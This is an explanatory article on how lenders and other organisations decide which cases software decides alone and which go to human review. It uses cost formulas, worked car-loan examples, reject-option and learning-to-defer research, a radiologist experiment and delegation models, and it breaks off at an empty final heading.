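# When organisations let automated systems decide without human review

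## What does it mean to let a system decide without human review?

Many banks, insurers, employers and public agencies now let software make some of their decisions about individual people. An automated decision takes effect without a person examining the case. Human review means a person examines the case and has the power and information to change the outcome. Many organisations use both, so they have to choose which cases a person will review.

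Most of the evidence on how organisations make this choice comes from consumer lending. Lenders automated early. According to Fintech Takes, an industry publication, software has handled most small personal loans and card limits for decades, with employees handling exceptions and large loans. Lenders also learn within a few years whether their decisions were sound, at least for the applicants they accepted, because a borrower either repays or defaults.

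### From the dealer to the answer

Car loans in the United States are one example. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) describes the usual process, which starts at the dealership. About 90 percent of these loans are indirect, meaning that the dealer acts as an intermediary between the buyer and the lender. Once the buyer has picked a car and agreed a price, the dealer's finance agent can send one application electronically to several lenders. The application lists the buyer's address, monthly income, housing costs and Social Security number, along with the vehicle and the proposed terms.

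The lender that wins the business typically buys the finished contract from the dealer. Santander Consumer USA, a large car lender, says in its *DRIVE 2025-2 Final Prospectus* (2025) that a dealer generally has to take a contract back if the dealer's statements about how the loan came about prove false. Those statements typically do not cover whether the borrower is a good risk, which the lender judges for itself.

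To decide on a car loan, the lender pulls a credit report from one of the three national credit bureaus. If the applicant has enough borrowing history, the report includes a FICO score, the standard American credit score, where a higher number means a better record. The lender usually adds a second score from its own custom formula, often built by an outside scoring company. It considers both scores along with the loan as a share of the car's value, the monthly payment and total debts as shares of income, and the car's age and mileage.

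All of this is hard information, facts that a lender can record and compare as numbers. Soft information, such as an impression of the applicant or context about the deal, is difficult to express as numbers. In *FinTech Competition in Lending*, Vives (2025) distinguishes traditional banks, which rely partly on soft information, from fintechs (lenders built around software), which use only hard information. He also notes that the boundary between hard and soft information moves because much of the new technology turns soft information into data.

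Software can process hard information with a scoring rule or a learned model. A scoring rule is a fixed formula that turns recorded facts about an applicant into a score, with cut-offs that settle the decision. For example, a rule might add points for each year in the same job, subtract points for each missed payment, and approve anyone above a certain total. A learned model is a predictor that machine learning has fitted to past data and that the lender keeps unchanged while it scores cases. The two overlap, since statisticians commonly use past loans to set the points on a scorecard too, but a learned model can combine far more facts in far more ways than anyone could write on a card. Both return a number for whatever data they receive. An AI agent, by contrast, is a learned system that receives a goal and chooses its own steps, such as gathering documents, using tools and deciding. Fintech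 Takes expects such agents to telephone an employer to confirm that an applicant works there.

The car lender's software now approves the application, rejects it or passes it to a credit analyst. It typically approves applicants automatically if they have a clean record, steady finances and a sensible deal. It automatically rejects those with a record of missed debts, a heavy debt burden, a low score or a loan that is large for the car. The decision doesn't depend on any single number alone, and Khoei notes that many combinations of these factors can lead to approval.

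Sending a case to a person is called a referral, and lenders do it for two reasons. The terms may fall outside the limits for automatic approval without being bad enough for rejection, or the data may be incomplete or contradictory, such as when the Social Security number and the address do not match. Applicants referred for the second reason may be good risks whom the software cannot assess.

The analyst then makes her own judgement of the case. She does not see everything that went into the algorithm's recommendation, and works from the lender's guidelines, the application, the credit report and any past dealings with the applicant. She can ring the dealer to clear up a discrepancy. She also has discretion, the freedom to depart from what the rule or model recommends. Khoei gives the example that an analyst can give less weight to an old bankruptcy, which can lower a credit score for seven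 to ten years even when the borrower's finances have since recovered. She can also notice that the stated income is implausible for the stated occupation, or be stricter with workers from an industry that is laying people off. She sends her answer to the dealer electronically, and may attach conditions such as a co-applicant, a bigger down payment or a cheaper car.

An override is a human decision that differs from the system's recommendation. If the software refers a case to an analyst without recommending anything, the analyst's decision is not an override.

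### Four ways to divide the work

Let *p* be the predicted probability that an applicant defaults, and let the lender choose a lower cut-off *a* and a higher cut-off *b*. The software approves the application if *p* is at or below *a*, rejects it if *p* is at or above *b*, and refers it to an analyst if *p* is in between, a range called the review band. For example, if the cut-offs were 3 and 12 percent, the software would immediately approve an applicant at 2 percent and reject one at 15 percent, while one at 7 percent would wait for an analyst. The software also refers applications with missing or contradictory data, whatever the value of *p*.

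If the band between *a* and *b* covers everybody, a person decides every case. If *a* and *b* meet, the system decides every case except those with data problems. Organisations use both extremes as well as the middle. There is also a fourth possibility, advice, which the width of the band does not capture.

*The person decides alone.* A loan officer may look at a credit score, but no system recommends a decision. Among the car lenders Khoei studied, only Fifth Third Bank relied entirely on manual underwriting, in which a person decides whether to lend and on what terms. Several of the others automate nearly everything.

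*The system advises.* Software produces a recommendation for every case, and a person signs off each one.

*The system decides most cases and refers the rest.* The car-loan route described above works this way. American mortgage lending has a variant in which the software can find that a loan qualifies but cannot reject one. Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, has software called Desktop Underwriter that classes an application as "Accept" or "Caution". The Federal Housing Administration's scorecard for the mortgages it insures gives "Accept" or "Refer". Khoei explains that in both systems the less favourable result requires a human underwriter to work through the file.

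*The system decides every case.* Vives cites MyBank, a Chinese online bank 30 percent owned by the technology company Ant Group. Borrowers there complete an application in three minutes and get approval in one second, with no human intervention.

An organisation can use different levels of human review for different decisions. A lender might let software decide small loan applications, send large ones to an analyst, and have different review rules for rejections and approvals.

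### Authority on paper

The advisory arrangement is hard to classify. Suppose an officer signs 1,000 decisions in a month and every one matches the recommendation on her screen. She is formally the decision-maker, but if her employer replaced her with a rule that accepted every recommendation, all 1,000 applicants would get the same answer as before. Economists who study organisations distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the outcome. An officer who always accepts the recommendation has only formal authority, while whoever designed and set up the software has real authority.

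A perfect record of agreement does not quite prove this, though, because she may have checked every file and found the recommendation sound. The question is whether she had what she needed to notice a wrong recommendation, and would then have decided differently. An employer could find out by including a few cases with deliberately bad recommendations. Counting overrides is less informative, because a low count fits both a good system with an attentive reviewer and a reviewer who has stopped reading.

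Part of the test is what information the reviewer has. If the officer sees little beyond a score and a recommendation, she has no grounds for disagreeing, whatever her job title. The car-loan analyst is in a better position, even though the lender hides part of the algorithm's reasoning from her, because she makes her own assessment from the file and that assessment decides the cases referred to her. So a lender that refers a fifth of its applications to analysts like her may well leave more to human judgement than a lender whose officers sign every decision without changing any.

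### From the case to the policy

Even when no one reviews individual cases, people still shape the decisions by choosing the cut-offs, the facts that count towards the score and the circumstances that trigger a referral. Khoei found signs of such choices in loan records. At Nissan's finance arm, the chance that a loan had gone through automatically jumped by 16 percentage points at a FICO score of 720, and Volkswagen's showed similar jumps at 660 and 700. Borrowers on either side of these scores looked similar in other respects, so someone at each company probably chose these round numbers as cut-offs.

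Someone also chose what the system should predict. In Khoei's main sample, 1.2 percent of loans defaulted within 12 months and 4.7 percent within 36. A model that predicts early default may rank applicants differently from one that predicts default over three years, and the lender cannot determine from the data which outcome it should care about.

People continue to shape an automated system's decisions after it launches. GM Financial's *U.S. loan, lease & floorplan securitization platforms* (2026), an investor presentation from General Motors' lending arm, describes custom scorecards used alongside underwriting teams. The company adjusts how much risk it accepts through credit policies and program parameters, and checks every quarter that the characteristics behind the scorecards remain statistically consistent. The people doing this work decide what sort of applicant gets financing, without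 ruling on individual applications.

An analyst judges one applicant with the file in front of her, while the people who set policy judge a whole class of applicants, most of whom have not applied yet. An analyst who misreads a file gets one case wrong, and a colleague may well err in the opposite direction on the next. A badly placed cut-off gives the wrong answer to everyone on the wrong side of it until somebody moves it. Ally, an American bank with a large car-loan business, decided 15.5 million applications in 2025. At that volume, a policy change that reversed 1% of decisions would affect 155,000 applications a year.

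### Counting automated decisions

An automation rate is the share of decisions that an organisation makes without human review. These rates are hard to compare across lenders because they depend heavily on the denominator. A lender can calculate its rate from all the applications it received or only from the loans it made, and the second method leaves out every rejection, including the automatic ones.

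The size of the problem is easy to work out. Let *A* be the share of applications that a lender approves, *s* the share of approvals that are automatic, and *r* the share of rejections that are automatic. Then

automation rate over applications = *A* × *s* + (1 − *A*) × *r*

whereas a count over approved loans gives *s* alone. For a realistic value of *A*, Cox Automotive's *Dealertrack Credit Availability Index* (2026) put the approval rate for American car loans at 70.9 percent in February 2026. Take a lender with that approval rate which automates 90 percent of its approvals. If analysts make all its rejections, its automation rate over applications is about 64 percent. If software makes them all, the rate is about 93 percent. Both lenders could truthfully publish the figure of 90.

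An approved application also does not always become a loan. Ally made $43.7 billion of consumer car loans and other car financing in 2025. At roughly $31,000 each, the average in Khoei's main sample, that would be about 1.4 million contracts, or one for every eleven applications. This estimate is crude because the sample covers only new cars and earlier years. Much of the gap may not be due to rejections, because a dealer can send the same application to several lenders and only one of them ends up with the loan.

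Upstart runs an online marketplace whose models assess borrowers for banks, credit unions and investors. Its *Form 10-Q/A* (2026) reports that 91 percent of loans originated in the three months to 30 June 2026, excluding a revolving credit product, were "fully automated". Over the same period, only 19.7 percent of the rate inquiries that the company considered legitimate became loans. The automation rate therefore covers only about a fifth of the people who asked. Of the rest, some were refused and others presumably turned down an offer.

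In another respect, Upstart's measure is stricter than a count of automated credit decisions. A personal loan qualifies only if it needs no human involvement by the company from the first rate request to funding. If an employee has to check a pay stub, the loan does not count, even if a model alone assessed the credit risk. For car loans and home equity lines, the measure covers the process only up to approval, because local rules and outside parties can require human action before funding.

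A single company-wide figure can also obscure differences between products. On Upstart's *UPST Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), management said that just over a quarter of its home loans in the first three months of the year were fully automated. Small personal loans and home equity lines are different businesses, and the overall percentage will change as the mix between them changes, even if the company handles each product exactly as before.

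Khoei's data have a similar gap. They come from a federal rule that requires issuers of publicly traded bonds backed by car loans to report on each loan, including whether a person or a system underwrote it. This makes the data unusually good for comparing lenders, but they include only loans that lenders made and then packaged into bonds. If a lender's software rejected half of all applicants and its analysts approved the rest by hand, the data would show its underwriting as wholly manual.

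## When is a human review worth its cost?

A human review can help only if it changes the decision. If an analyst spends half an hour approving an application that the software would have approved anyway, the lender has paid for that time and got nothing in return. Analysts sometimes make the decision worse by turning down people who would have repaid. A lender should therefore review a case only if the expected gain from good changes, minus the expected harm from bad ones, exceeds the cost of the review.

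### The condition in symbols

This comparison uses six quantities. As before, *p* is the predicted probability that the applicant defaults. The lender earns *G* if the borrower repays and loses *L* if the borrower defaults. The reviewer catches a share *d* of the applicants who would default and wrongly rejects a share *f* of those who would repay. Each review costs *c*.

Without a reviewer, the lender can only approve or reject. Rejecting neither earns nor loses money, while approving earns (1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L* on average. Approval breaks even when *p* equals *G* / (*G* + *L*), so the software should approve applicants below that risk and reject those above it.

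Below the break-even risk, the software would have approved the loan. A review helps there by stopping a bad loan and does harm by stopping a good one, so it pays if

*p* × *d* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *G* > *c*

Above the break-even risk, the software would have rejected the applicant. A review now helps by rescuing a good loan and does harm by letting a bad one through, so it pays if

(1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*) × *G* − *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* > *c*

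Solving these for *p* gives the two ends of the review band, the lower cut-off *a* and the higher cut-off *b*:

*a* = (*c* + *f* × *G*) / (*d* × *L* + *f* × *G*)

*b* = ((1 − *f*) × *G* − *c*) / ((1 − *f*) × *G* + (1 − *d*) × *L*)

### A worked example

A hypothetical lender earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $5,000 on a default. Approval without review breaks even at a default risk of 1,000 / 6,000, or 16.7 percent. A review costs $50, catches 40 percent of future defaulters and wrongly rejects 5 percent of good payers. Review is worth its cost when the default risk is between the lower cut-off of (50 + 50) / (2,000 + 50), or about 4.9 percent, and the higher cut-off of (950 − 50) / (950 + 3,000), or about 22.8 percent.

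Suppose 1,000 applicants each have a 10 percent risk of default, so that 100 would default. The analysts catch 40 of the defaulters, which saves $200,000. They also reject 45 of the 900 good payers, which costs $45,000 in lost earnings, and their time costs $50,000. The lender ends up $105,000 better off than if it had approved everybody.

At a 2 percent risk of default, the same analysts catch 8 of the 20 defaulters, which saves $40,000, but turn away 49 good payers worth $49,000. The lender would lose money on these reviews even if the analysts worked for free. At 30 percent, the lender would earn $665,000 from the 665 good payers the analysts approved but lose $900,000 on the 180 defaulters they let through, so it does better to reject the whole group without review.

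A review is worth most at the break-even risk of 16.7 percent, where software alone has the least basis for a decision. At that risk, its value before deducting the analyst's pay is (*d* − *f*) × *G* × *L* / (*G* + *L*), or about $292. Because the value depends on the difference between *d* and *f*, an analyst who rejects 40 percent of defaulters and 40 percent of good payers adds nothing. The lender could get the same result by rejecting 40 percent of applicants at random.

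The table shows how the band moves when one thing in the example changes.

| Change to the example | Review pays between |
|---|---|
| None | 4.9% and 22.8% |
| A review costs $150 | 9.8% and 20.3% |
| A review costs nothing | 2.4% and 24.1% |
| The reviewer catches only 20% of defaulters | 9.5% and 18.2% |
| 10% of good payers leave while they wait | 9.1% and 20.9% |
| Gains and losses are ten times larger | 2.7% and 23.9% |
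| Gains and losses are ten times smaller | Nowhere |

The row about waiting matters in car lending, where a dealer may have sent the same application to several lenders. The assumption is that a tenth of the good payers whom the analyst would approve take another lender's offer first, while the future defaulters, who presumably have fewer offers, stay. Such a delay narrows the band by more than a third, even though the analyst costs no more.

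### Larger loans and better predictions

A large loan may take somewhat longer to review than a small one, but probably not ten times longer. If the gains and losses grow tenfold and a review still costs $50, the band is almost as wide as if reviews were free. If the gains and losses shrink tenfold, no review is worth more than $29, so the lender should review nobody. In this example, a loan that would earn less than about $171 when repaid isn't worth reviewing, whatever its risk. This would explain why lenders let software decide most small personal loans and have employees review the large ones.

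Better prediction changes applicants' predicted risks, but not the cut-offs between which human review is worthwhile. Suppose 900 people apply for loans, 90 of them would default, and the lender cannot tell which. Everyone has a predicted risk of 10 percent, so an analyst reviews every application, and the lender makes about $454,500. If a better model finds that half the applicants have a 2 percent risk and half an 18 percent risk, only the riskier half needs review, and profit rises to about $481,000. If an even better model sorts the applicants into 600 at 2 percent and 300 at 26 percent, nobody falls between the cut-offs, and the lender makes $528,000 without any human review.

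But better prediction can also create work for analysts. If 700 applicants all appear to have a 4 percent risk, for example, the software approves them all. A new model might separate them into 100 with a 16 percent risk and 600 with a 2 percent risk. An analyst should then review the 100 riskier applicants, and each review adds about $228.

These calculations keep the analyst's skill fixed, so they may overstate her usefulness. If the new model was trained on the same facts that she used to rely on, she will catch fewer of the defaulters it misses, because the value of her review depends on information that the model lacks.

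### The reject option

Computer scientists have studied the same problem since at least 1970, when C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to answer. They call declining to answer the "reject option". In this term, "reject" means that the system withholds its decision, not that it turns the applicant down.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule for two possible answers. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and *c* for withholding an answer. The classifier should answer "yes" if the probability of yes is above 1 − *c*, answer "no" if it is below *c*, and withhold its answer in between. If *c* is 0.2, for instance, it withholds its answer when the probability of yes is between 20 and 80 percent. It answers "yes" at both 88 and 96 percent, since both are above the cut-off.

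Chow's rule is a special case of the lending condition. A perfect reviewer has *d* = 1 and *f* = 0, so the two cut-offs become *c* / *L* and 1 − *c* / *G*. If both errors cost 1, these are Chow's *c* and 1 − *c*. For the invented lender, a perfect reviewer at $50 would be worth using on all applicants with a risk between 1 and 95 percent. The analyst's band of 4.9 to 22.8 percent is narrower because the analyst misses most defaulters and turns away some good payers.

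Later research on "learning to defer" also accounts for the reviewer's mistakes. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) sets out the rule that a system should hand over a case if its own expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than the cost of asking. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) applies this rule to a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be dangerously warm for salmon. The paper assumes that missing a warm day costs 100 times as much as a review, and that a false alarm costs three times as much as a review. With a perfect reviewer, a prediction of "safe" is then worth reviewing if it has more than a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and a prediction of "warm" if that chance is above 33 percent.

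Yu and colleagues also work out how good a reviewer has to be. Sending her cases raises accuracy only if she is right more often than the model *on those cases*. In their river test, with simulated reviewers, that meant being right about 93 percent of the time. Comparing the reviewer's overall accuracy with the model's would be misleading, because a sensible policy sends her the cases the model is most likely to get wrong.

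### Prediction and judgement

To decide on a loan, a lender needs to know how likely the applicant is to default and what repayment and default are worth. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) separates prediction, which estimates how likely each outcome is, from judgement, which works out the payoffs. In lending, prediction provides the probability of default. An analyst uses judgement when she realises that an applicant's employer is also a large customer of the bank, so refusing him could cost the bank more than his loan would earn.

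The model has a safe action and a risky one. A machine sometimes identifies the true state of the world. Otherwise it provides no information, and the decision-maker takes the safe action. When the machine does identify the state, the risky action is the better choice half the time. A person exercising judgement may then discover a hidden opportunity that makes the risky action more attractive, or a hidden cost that makes it less so.

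Suppose refusing a loan is the safe action and granting it the risky one. When predictions are poor, the lender mostly refuses, so an analyst is useful for finding good loans it would otherwise miss. As predictions improve, the lender grants more loans without her input, and her skill at finding hidden trouble becomes more valuable. Better prediction therefore replaces judgement about hidden opportunities but increases the value of judgement about hidden costs. Within the review band, the analyst likewise looks for bad loans below 16.7 percent and good ones above it.

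In the published version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues (2019) also find that people will delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would improve them. Attention is limited, and a person who oversees many kinds of decision may judge each one less well, so it can be better to hand some over completely and concentrate on the rest.

For the invented lender, reviewing an applicant with a 7 percent risk gains $43.50 after paying the analyst. But if her day is already full, she can review this file only by dropping another, which might have gained $100. Counting that lost gain, the review costs $150, and the band of risks worth reviewing shrinks to between 9.8 and 20.3 percent. The software should then decide the 7 percent case, even though the analyst would have decided it better.

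Yu and colleagues prove that an organisation that can review only a limited number of cases should start with those where a review saves the most. Each extra review then saves less than the one before. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) makes the cost of a referral depend on the queue and includes the cost of keeping cases waiting. A fixed range of cases for review would therefore be too wide at busy times and too narrow at quiet ones.

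### Testing the condition on X-rays

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this trade-off by having 227 professional radiologists diagnose past patients from a set of 324 cases. Every radiologist saw the chest X-ray. The researchers varied whether she also saw an AI system's probabilities for each condition, and whether she saw the patient's clinical history, such as the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results. In part of the experiment, the same radiologist read the same patient's case under all four combinations, with at least two weeks between readings so that she would forget the earlier one.

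The AI system was CheXpert, an image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays, which had no access to the clinical history. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored every diagnosis against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. "Accurate" in this study therefore means close to that average, which may be wrong.

The AI on its own was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 percent. Radiologists who saw the AI's predictions moved their answers towards the AI's, but on average they became no more accurate. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure.

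The researchers traced this to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, and they treated it as independent even though both came from the same X-ray. Suppose one patient in ten has a condition, and a radiologist who notices a faint shadow puts the chance at 30 percent. If the AI also gives 30 percent because of the same shadow, she has learned nothing new and should stay at 30. If she instead treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence and gives it full weight, hers will rise to about 62 percent. At roughly a quarter of full weight, which is close to what the researchers estimated, it will still rise to about 38 percent.

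These errors explain why assigning each case to either the person or the AI can work better than combining them. When the AI is confident, it does better alone than a radiologist who can see its answer, and letting it decide alone saves her time. The radiologist does better on cases where the AI is unsure if she doesn't see its answer, which can mislead her. In the study, AI help also did not make the radiologists faster, so a combined reading costs as much as an unaided one.

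They then set the cost of each reading by a radiologist at $10. If missing a case of airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. At $100 a miss, a reading has to prevent the equivalent of one missed diagnosis in every ten patients to pay for itself, but at $10,000 one in a thousand is enough. When a miss is costly enough, radiologists should take part in 51 percent of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The split that minimised costly errors also saved $4.90 of radiologists' time per patient, compared with having them read every case unaided.

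The advice to keep people and AI apart depends on those errors in reasoning, which training might correct. A perfect reasoner with both sources of information would have been more accurate than 86 percent of the radiologists, and 48 percent of the radiologists did improve on average with the AI's help. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point with a theoretical model, in which the overlap between what the person and the AI know helps determine whether assistance improves or impairs decisions.

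A person can also supply a fact and leave the decision to the model, which the radiologists did not try. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) constructs a case where the model has one fact, the expert has another, and the right answer depends on both. Neither alone does better than chance, so no way of dividing the cases between them helps, but a model that receives both facts is always right. A car lender could do something similar by having an analyst ring the applicant's employer, enter the confirmed income and let the software score the application again.

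It is unclear how much human review gains in practice. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online experiment in which people judged whether statements were true. The best policy let the AI decide when it was confident and left the rest to people. Also showing people the AI's assessment added almost nothing, and feeding their answers back into a combined model would have added little more. The researchers also estimated what would happen if they replaced GPT-4o, the model in the experiment, with the 2026 model GPT-5.6 Sol. The best policy still sent a substantial though much smaller share of statements to people, but it was barely more accurate than full automation. Since this comparison excludes the cost of people's time, even a small review cost might make full automation the better choice. However, the participants were not trained fact-checkers,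 and review by specialists might remain useful for longer as AI improves.

### What the condition leaves out

The formulas treat *d* and *f* as fixed, but reviewers respond to incentives and may try less hard when they expect the software to be right. The formulas also treat *p* as known, but a lender has only an estimate.

An uncertain risk estimate is not by itself a reason to review a case. The average profit from approving or reviewing an applicant is linear in *p*, so an applicant whose risk is equally likely to be 2 or 6 percent is worth the same on average as one at exactly 4 percent. The lender earns less when the estimate is wrong on average. If the software assigns a 4 percent risk to a group that defaults at 12 percent, it approves them all and the lender earns $280 on each. It would have earned $426 on each with reviews, but nothing in the score indicates that they are needed.

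For this reason the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns against using Chow's rule when the probabilities are only estimates from data. The alternatives also have problems. Yu and colleagues trained a separate model to predict when their river model would be wrong. It ranked the risky days slightly better than the river model's own confidence did, but the resulting policy cost 0.567 review-units a day, compared with 0.416 for Chow's rule. The separate model had to estimate very small risks from only 1,195 days of data to place the 1 percent cut-off correctly.

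The researchers also added a check for conditions unlike those in the training data and tried the system at ten new river stations. The check flagged every day as unfamiliar. Sending every case to a person was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, but only if reviewers were assumed to make no mistakes and to be available without limit. When a model meets unfamiliar conditions, an organisation is likely to need the most reviewers at a time when it has the fewest available.

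The condition also applies to each case separately, so it does not account for errors that affect many cases at once. Suppose the invented lender has 1,000 applicants, each with a predicted risk of 4 percent. That is below the lower cut-off of 4.9 percent, so the software approves them all, and the expected profit is $760,000. Now suppose the 4 percent is an average of two possibilities. There is a nine in ten chance that the group's risk is 2 percent, and a one in ten chance that the model is wrong about the whole group and the risk is 22 percent. The expected profit is still $760,000, but the lender now has a one in ten chance of losing $320,000, which a small lender might not survive.

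In this situation, reviewing some of the applicants would pay even though each review loses money on its own. At an average risk of 4 percent, each review loses the lender $18, so 200 reviews lose $3,600. The analysts would reject about 11 of the 200 applicants if the true risk were 2 percent and about 25 if it were 22 percent, a large enough difference to reveal the higher risk in most cases. If the risk were 22 percent and the lender stopped lending to the other 800 applicants, it would avoid losing $256,000. Since the chance of that risk is one in ten, the expected saving is about $25,600 if the reviews detect it, or seven times what they cost.

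## How do incentives and gaming affect who should decide?

Analysts who try less hard because they expect the software to be right learn less about the applicants. Analysts may also favour different loans from the ones their employer wants, and applicants may tell the lender whatever gets them approved. Changing who decides may therefore change how much the lender knows about its applicants.

### How much choice to give an informed person

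Economists call the party that hands over a decision the principal and the one who receives it the agent. Here the lender is the principal and its loan officer is the agent. An officer who has met the borrower knows things her employer does not, but she may also enjoy closing deals and want to lend more than her employer would. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes the resulting trade-off, in which giving the agent more real authority encourages her initiative but reduces the principal's control.

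The lender can also let her decide within limits. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, study a principal who cannot tie the agent's pay to her choices but can commit to a set of permitted decisions. When their aims are close enough, the best set is an interval, such as any loan up to a fixed limit.

A model in Jia (2026), *Random Cap*, shows where to set the limit. Suppose a group of applicants have identical recorded facts. After meeting each one, the officer wants to lend an amount that is equally likely to fall anywhere between $50,000 and $150,000, and the lender would always prefer to lend $10,000 less. The best limit is then $130,000. It affects only borrowers to whom the officer would have lent more than that. The lender would prefer to lend them between $120,000 and $140,000, so $130,000 is right on average.

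The table shows what happens as the disagreement grows. The typical error is the root-mean-square gap between the actual loan and the one the lender would have chosen if it had known what the officer knew.

| Officer wants to lend this much extra | Best limit | Typical error, free choice | Typical error, best limit | Typical error, best single amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $130,000 | $10,000 | $9,300 | $28,900 |
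| $30,000 | $90,000 | $30,000 | $23,200 | $28,900 |
| $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $28,900 | $28,900 |

In the last row, the limit has dropped to the smallest amount the officer would ever want to lend, so she has no choice left. She is in the same position under a scoring rule, which ignores whatever she learned beyond the recorded facts.

The size of the disagreement matters only relative to the value of her knowledge. If that knowledge changed the right amount by no more than $20,000 in total, a disagreement of $10,000 would be enough to justify a single fixed amount. Lending records fit this reasoning. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2020) find in *Rise of the Machines* that the machine's advantage is largest where loans are complex and conflicts of interest are most likely. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) find in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* that officers add less where such conflicts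 are greater.

Allowing only certain loan amounts can work better than setting an upper limit. Suppose the officer only ever wants to lend $100,000 or $150,000, when the lender would prefer $90,000 or $140,000 respectively. Jia's version of this case shows that the lender can get exactly what it wants by allowing only $90,000 and $140,000. The officer picks whichever is closer to the amount she wants, which is also the one the lender prefers. No upper limit could achieve this, because any limit high enough to allow $140,000 would also let her lend $100,000 when the lender prefers $90,000.

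### Authority as a reason to investigate

So far the officer has not had to work for her information. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) examine what happens when she does and an AI system is also searching for the answer.

Applied to lending, their model has three possible deals for a small business. One is best for the lender, another is best for the analyst, and the third would hurt both. At first nobody can tell which is which, and the third is bad enough that turning the business away is better than guessing. The lender first gives the final decision to either the analyst or the AI. The analyst then decides how hard to investigate. Next, whichever of the two lacks authority reports its findings in a form the other can verify. Finally, the one with authority chooses.

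Let *e* be the probability that the analyst's investigation identifies the deals and *E* the probability that the AI identifies them. The lender earns *B* from its own favourite deal and a fraction α of that from the analyst's favourite. The analyst gets a personal benefit *w* from her favourite deal and a fraction β of that from the lender's. The AI always picks the lender's favourite when it can identify it. The lender can therefore expect

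*e* × α*B* + (1 − *e*) × *E* × *B* if the analyst decides

*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α*B* if the AI decides

If the analyst worked equally hard either way, the lender would never do worse by letting the AI decide. The lender would gain *e* × *E* × (1 − α) × *B*, because when both the AI and the analyst had identified the deals, the AI would choose the lender's favourite rather than the analyst's.

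But the analyst works harder when she has the authority to decide. If investigating reduces her payoff by *e*²/2, her best effort is *w* × (1 − β*E*) when she decides and *w* × (1 − *E*) when the AI decides. When the AI decides, her findings matter only if it has failed. When she decides, she can also use them to replace the lender's favourite deal with hers, so she has more reason to investigate. Athey and colleagues describe the danger of AI authority as the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel".

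Suppose the lender earns $1,000 from its favourite deal and $900 from the analyst's favourite. The analyst gets a benefit *w* of 0.9 from her own favourite and half as much from the lender's.

| AI identifies the deals | Analyst identifies them, if she decides | Lender earns | Analyst identifies them, if the AI decides | Lender earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (no AI) | 90% | $810 | – | – |
| 30% of the time | 77% | $759 | 63% | $697 |
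| 60% of the time | 63% | $789 | 36% | $730 |
| 80% of the time | 54% | $854 | 18% | $832 |
| 90% of the time | 50% | $900 | 9% | $908 |

The AI should have the final decision only if it succeeds more than 87.5 percent of the time. If it succeeds less than about 68 percent of the time, the lender would do better without any AI, even a free one. With a 60 percent success rate, the AI would add $60 by covering cases the analyst missed, if she kept up her effort. But she puts in less effort, and her success rate falls from 90 to 63 percent, which costs the lender $81.

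A lender that depends on its analysts' effort might choose to invest less in its AI's reliability, because analysts may put in less effort when the AI is more reliable. Athey and colleagues find that a lender can have reason to do this even when it and the analyst have exactly the same aims. A more reliable AI always benefits the lender if the analyst's effort responds little to it, or if her aims are so far from the lender's that her effort is worth little.

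The lender might even prefer a biased AI. Suppose the 60 percent AI, whenever it succeeds, recommends a deal that earns the lender only $800 and gives the analyst a tenth of what she gets from her favourite. She now has more to lose by relying on it, so she works harder, her success rate rises to 85 percent, and the lender earns $835 instead of $789. Athey and colleagues call this an "antagonistic AI". It helps only if the analyst has the final decision. If the AI decided, the same bias would not make her work harder, and the lender's earnings would fall from $730 to $610.

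These results depend on authority being the lender's only way to motivate the analyst. The model has no performance pay, and a lender that could reward analysts for loans that borrowers repay would have less reason to weaken its software. The analyst must also care which deal goes through. If she doesn't (*w* = 0), she makes no effort under either arrangement, and the lender should let the AI decide however unreliable it is. She also has to know how good the AI is. An analyst who wrongly believes that a poor system is excellent will still put in less effort, leaving the lender with a poor system and little investigation.

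### Committing to a rule

The applicant also has information. The lender can check some of it, such as a payment record, but other answers are easy to give and hard to verify, such as what the loan is for or how secure the business is. Economists call such statements cheap talk. Every applicant wants to sound like a good risk, so a lender that simply believes these answers learns nothing from them.

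A lender can sometimes get honest answers by committing in advance to how it will use them. *Adversarial Elicitation* (Iakovlev, 2026) gives the example of an auditor who scores banks between 0 and 1. The auditor wants to give sound banks a high score and weak banks a low one. Each bank knows its own quality and wants a high score. It values a score at its square root, which makes it averse to risk.

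Suppose 40 percent of the banks are sound. An auditor who knows only this does best by giving every bank a score of 0, which is right 60 percent of the time and yields an average payoff of 0.6. The auditor can do better by committing to a rule. A bank that reports being weak gets a score of one ninth, and a bank that reports being sound gets a one in three chance of a perfect score and otherwise gets 0. Both options are worth one third to any bank, so no bank gains by lying. If all the banks tell the truth, the auditor's average payoff rises to about 0.667.

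This arrangement works only if the auditor commits to it in advance. Otherwise, once the auditor believed that a bank was sound, it would want to award the perfect score without the gamble. All banks would expect this and claim to be sound. Software can keep the auditor from changing its mind if it applies the rule and nobody examines the case afterwards. Comparing accuracy would not show this advantage of automation.

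### Why full commitment can fail

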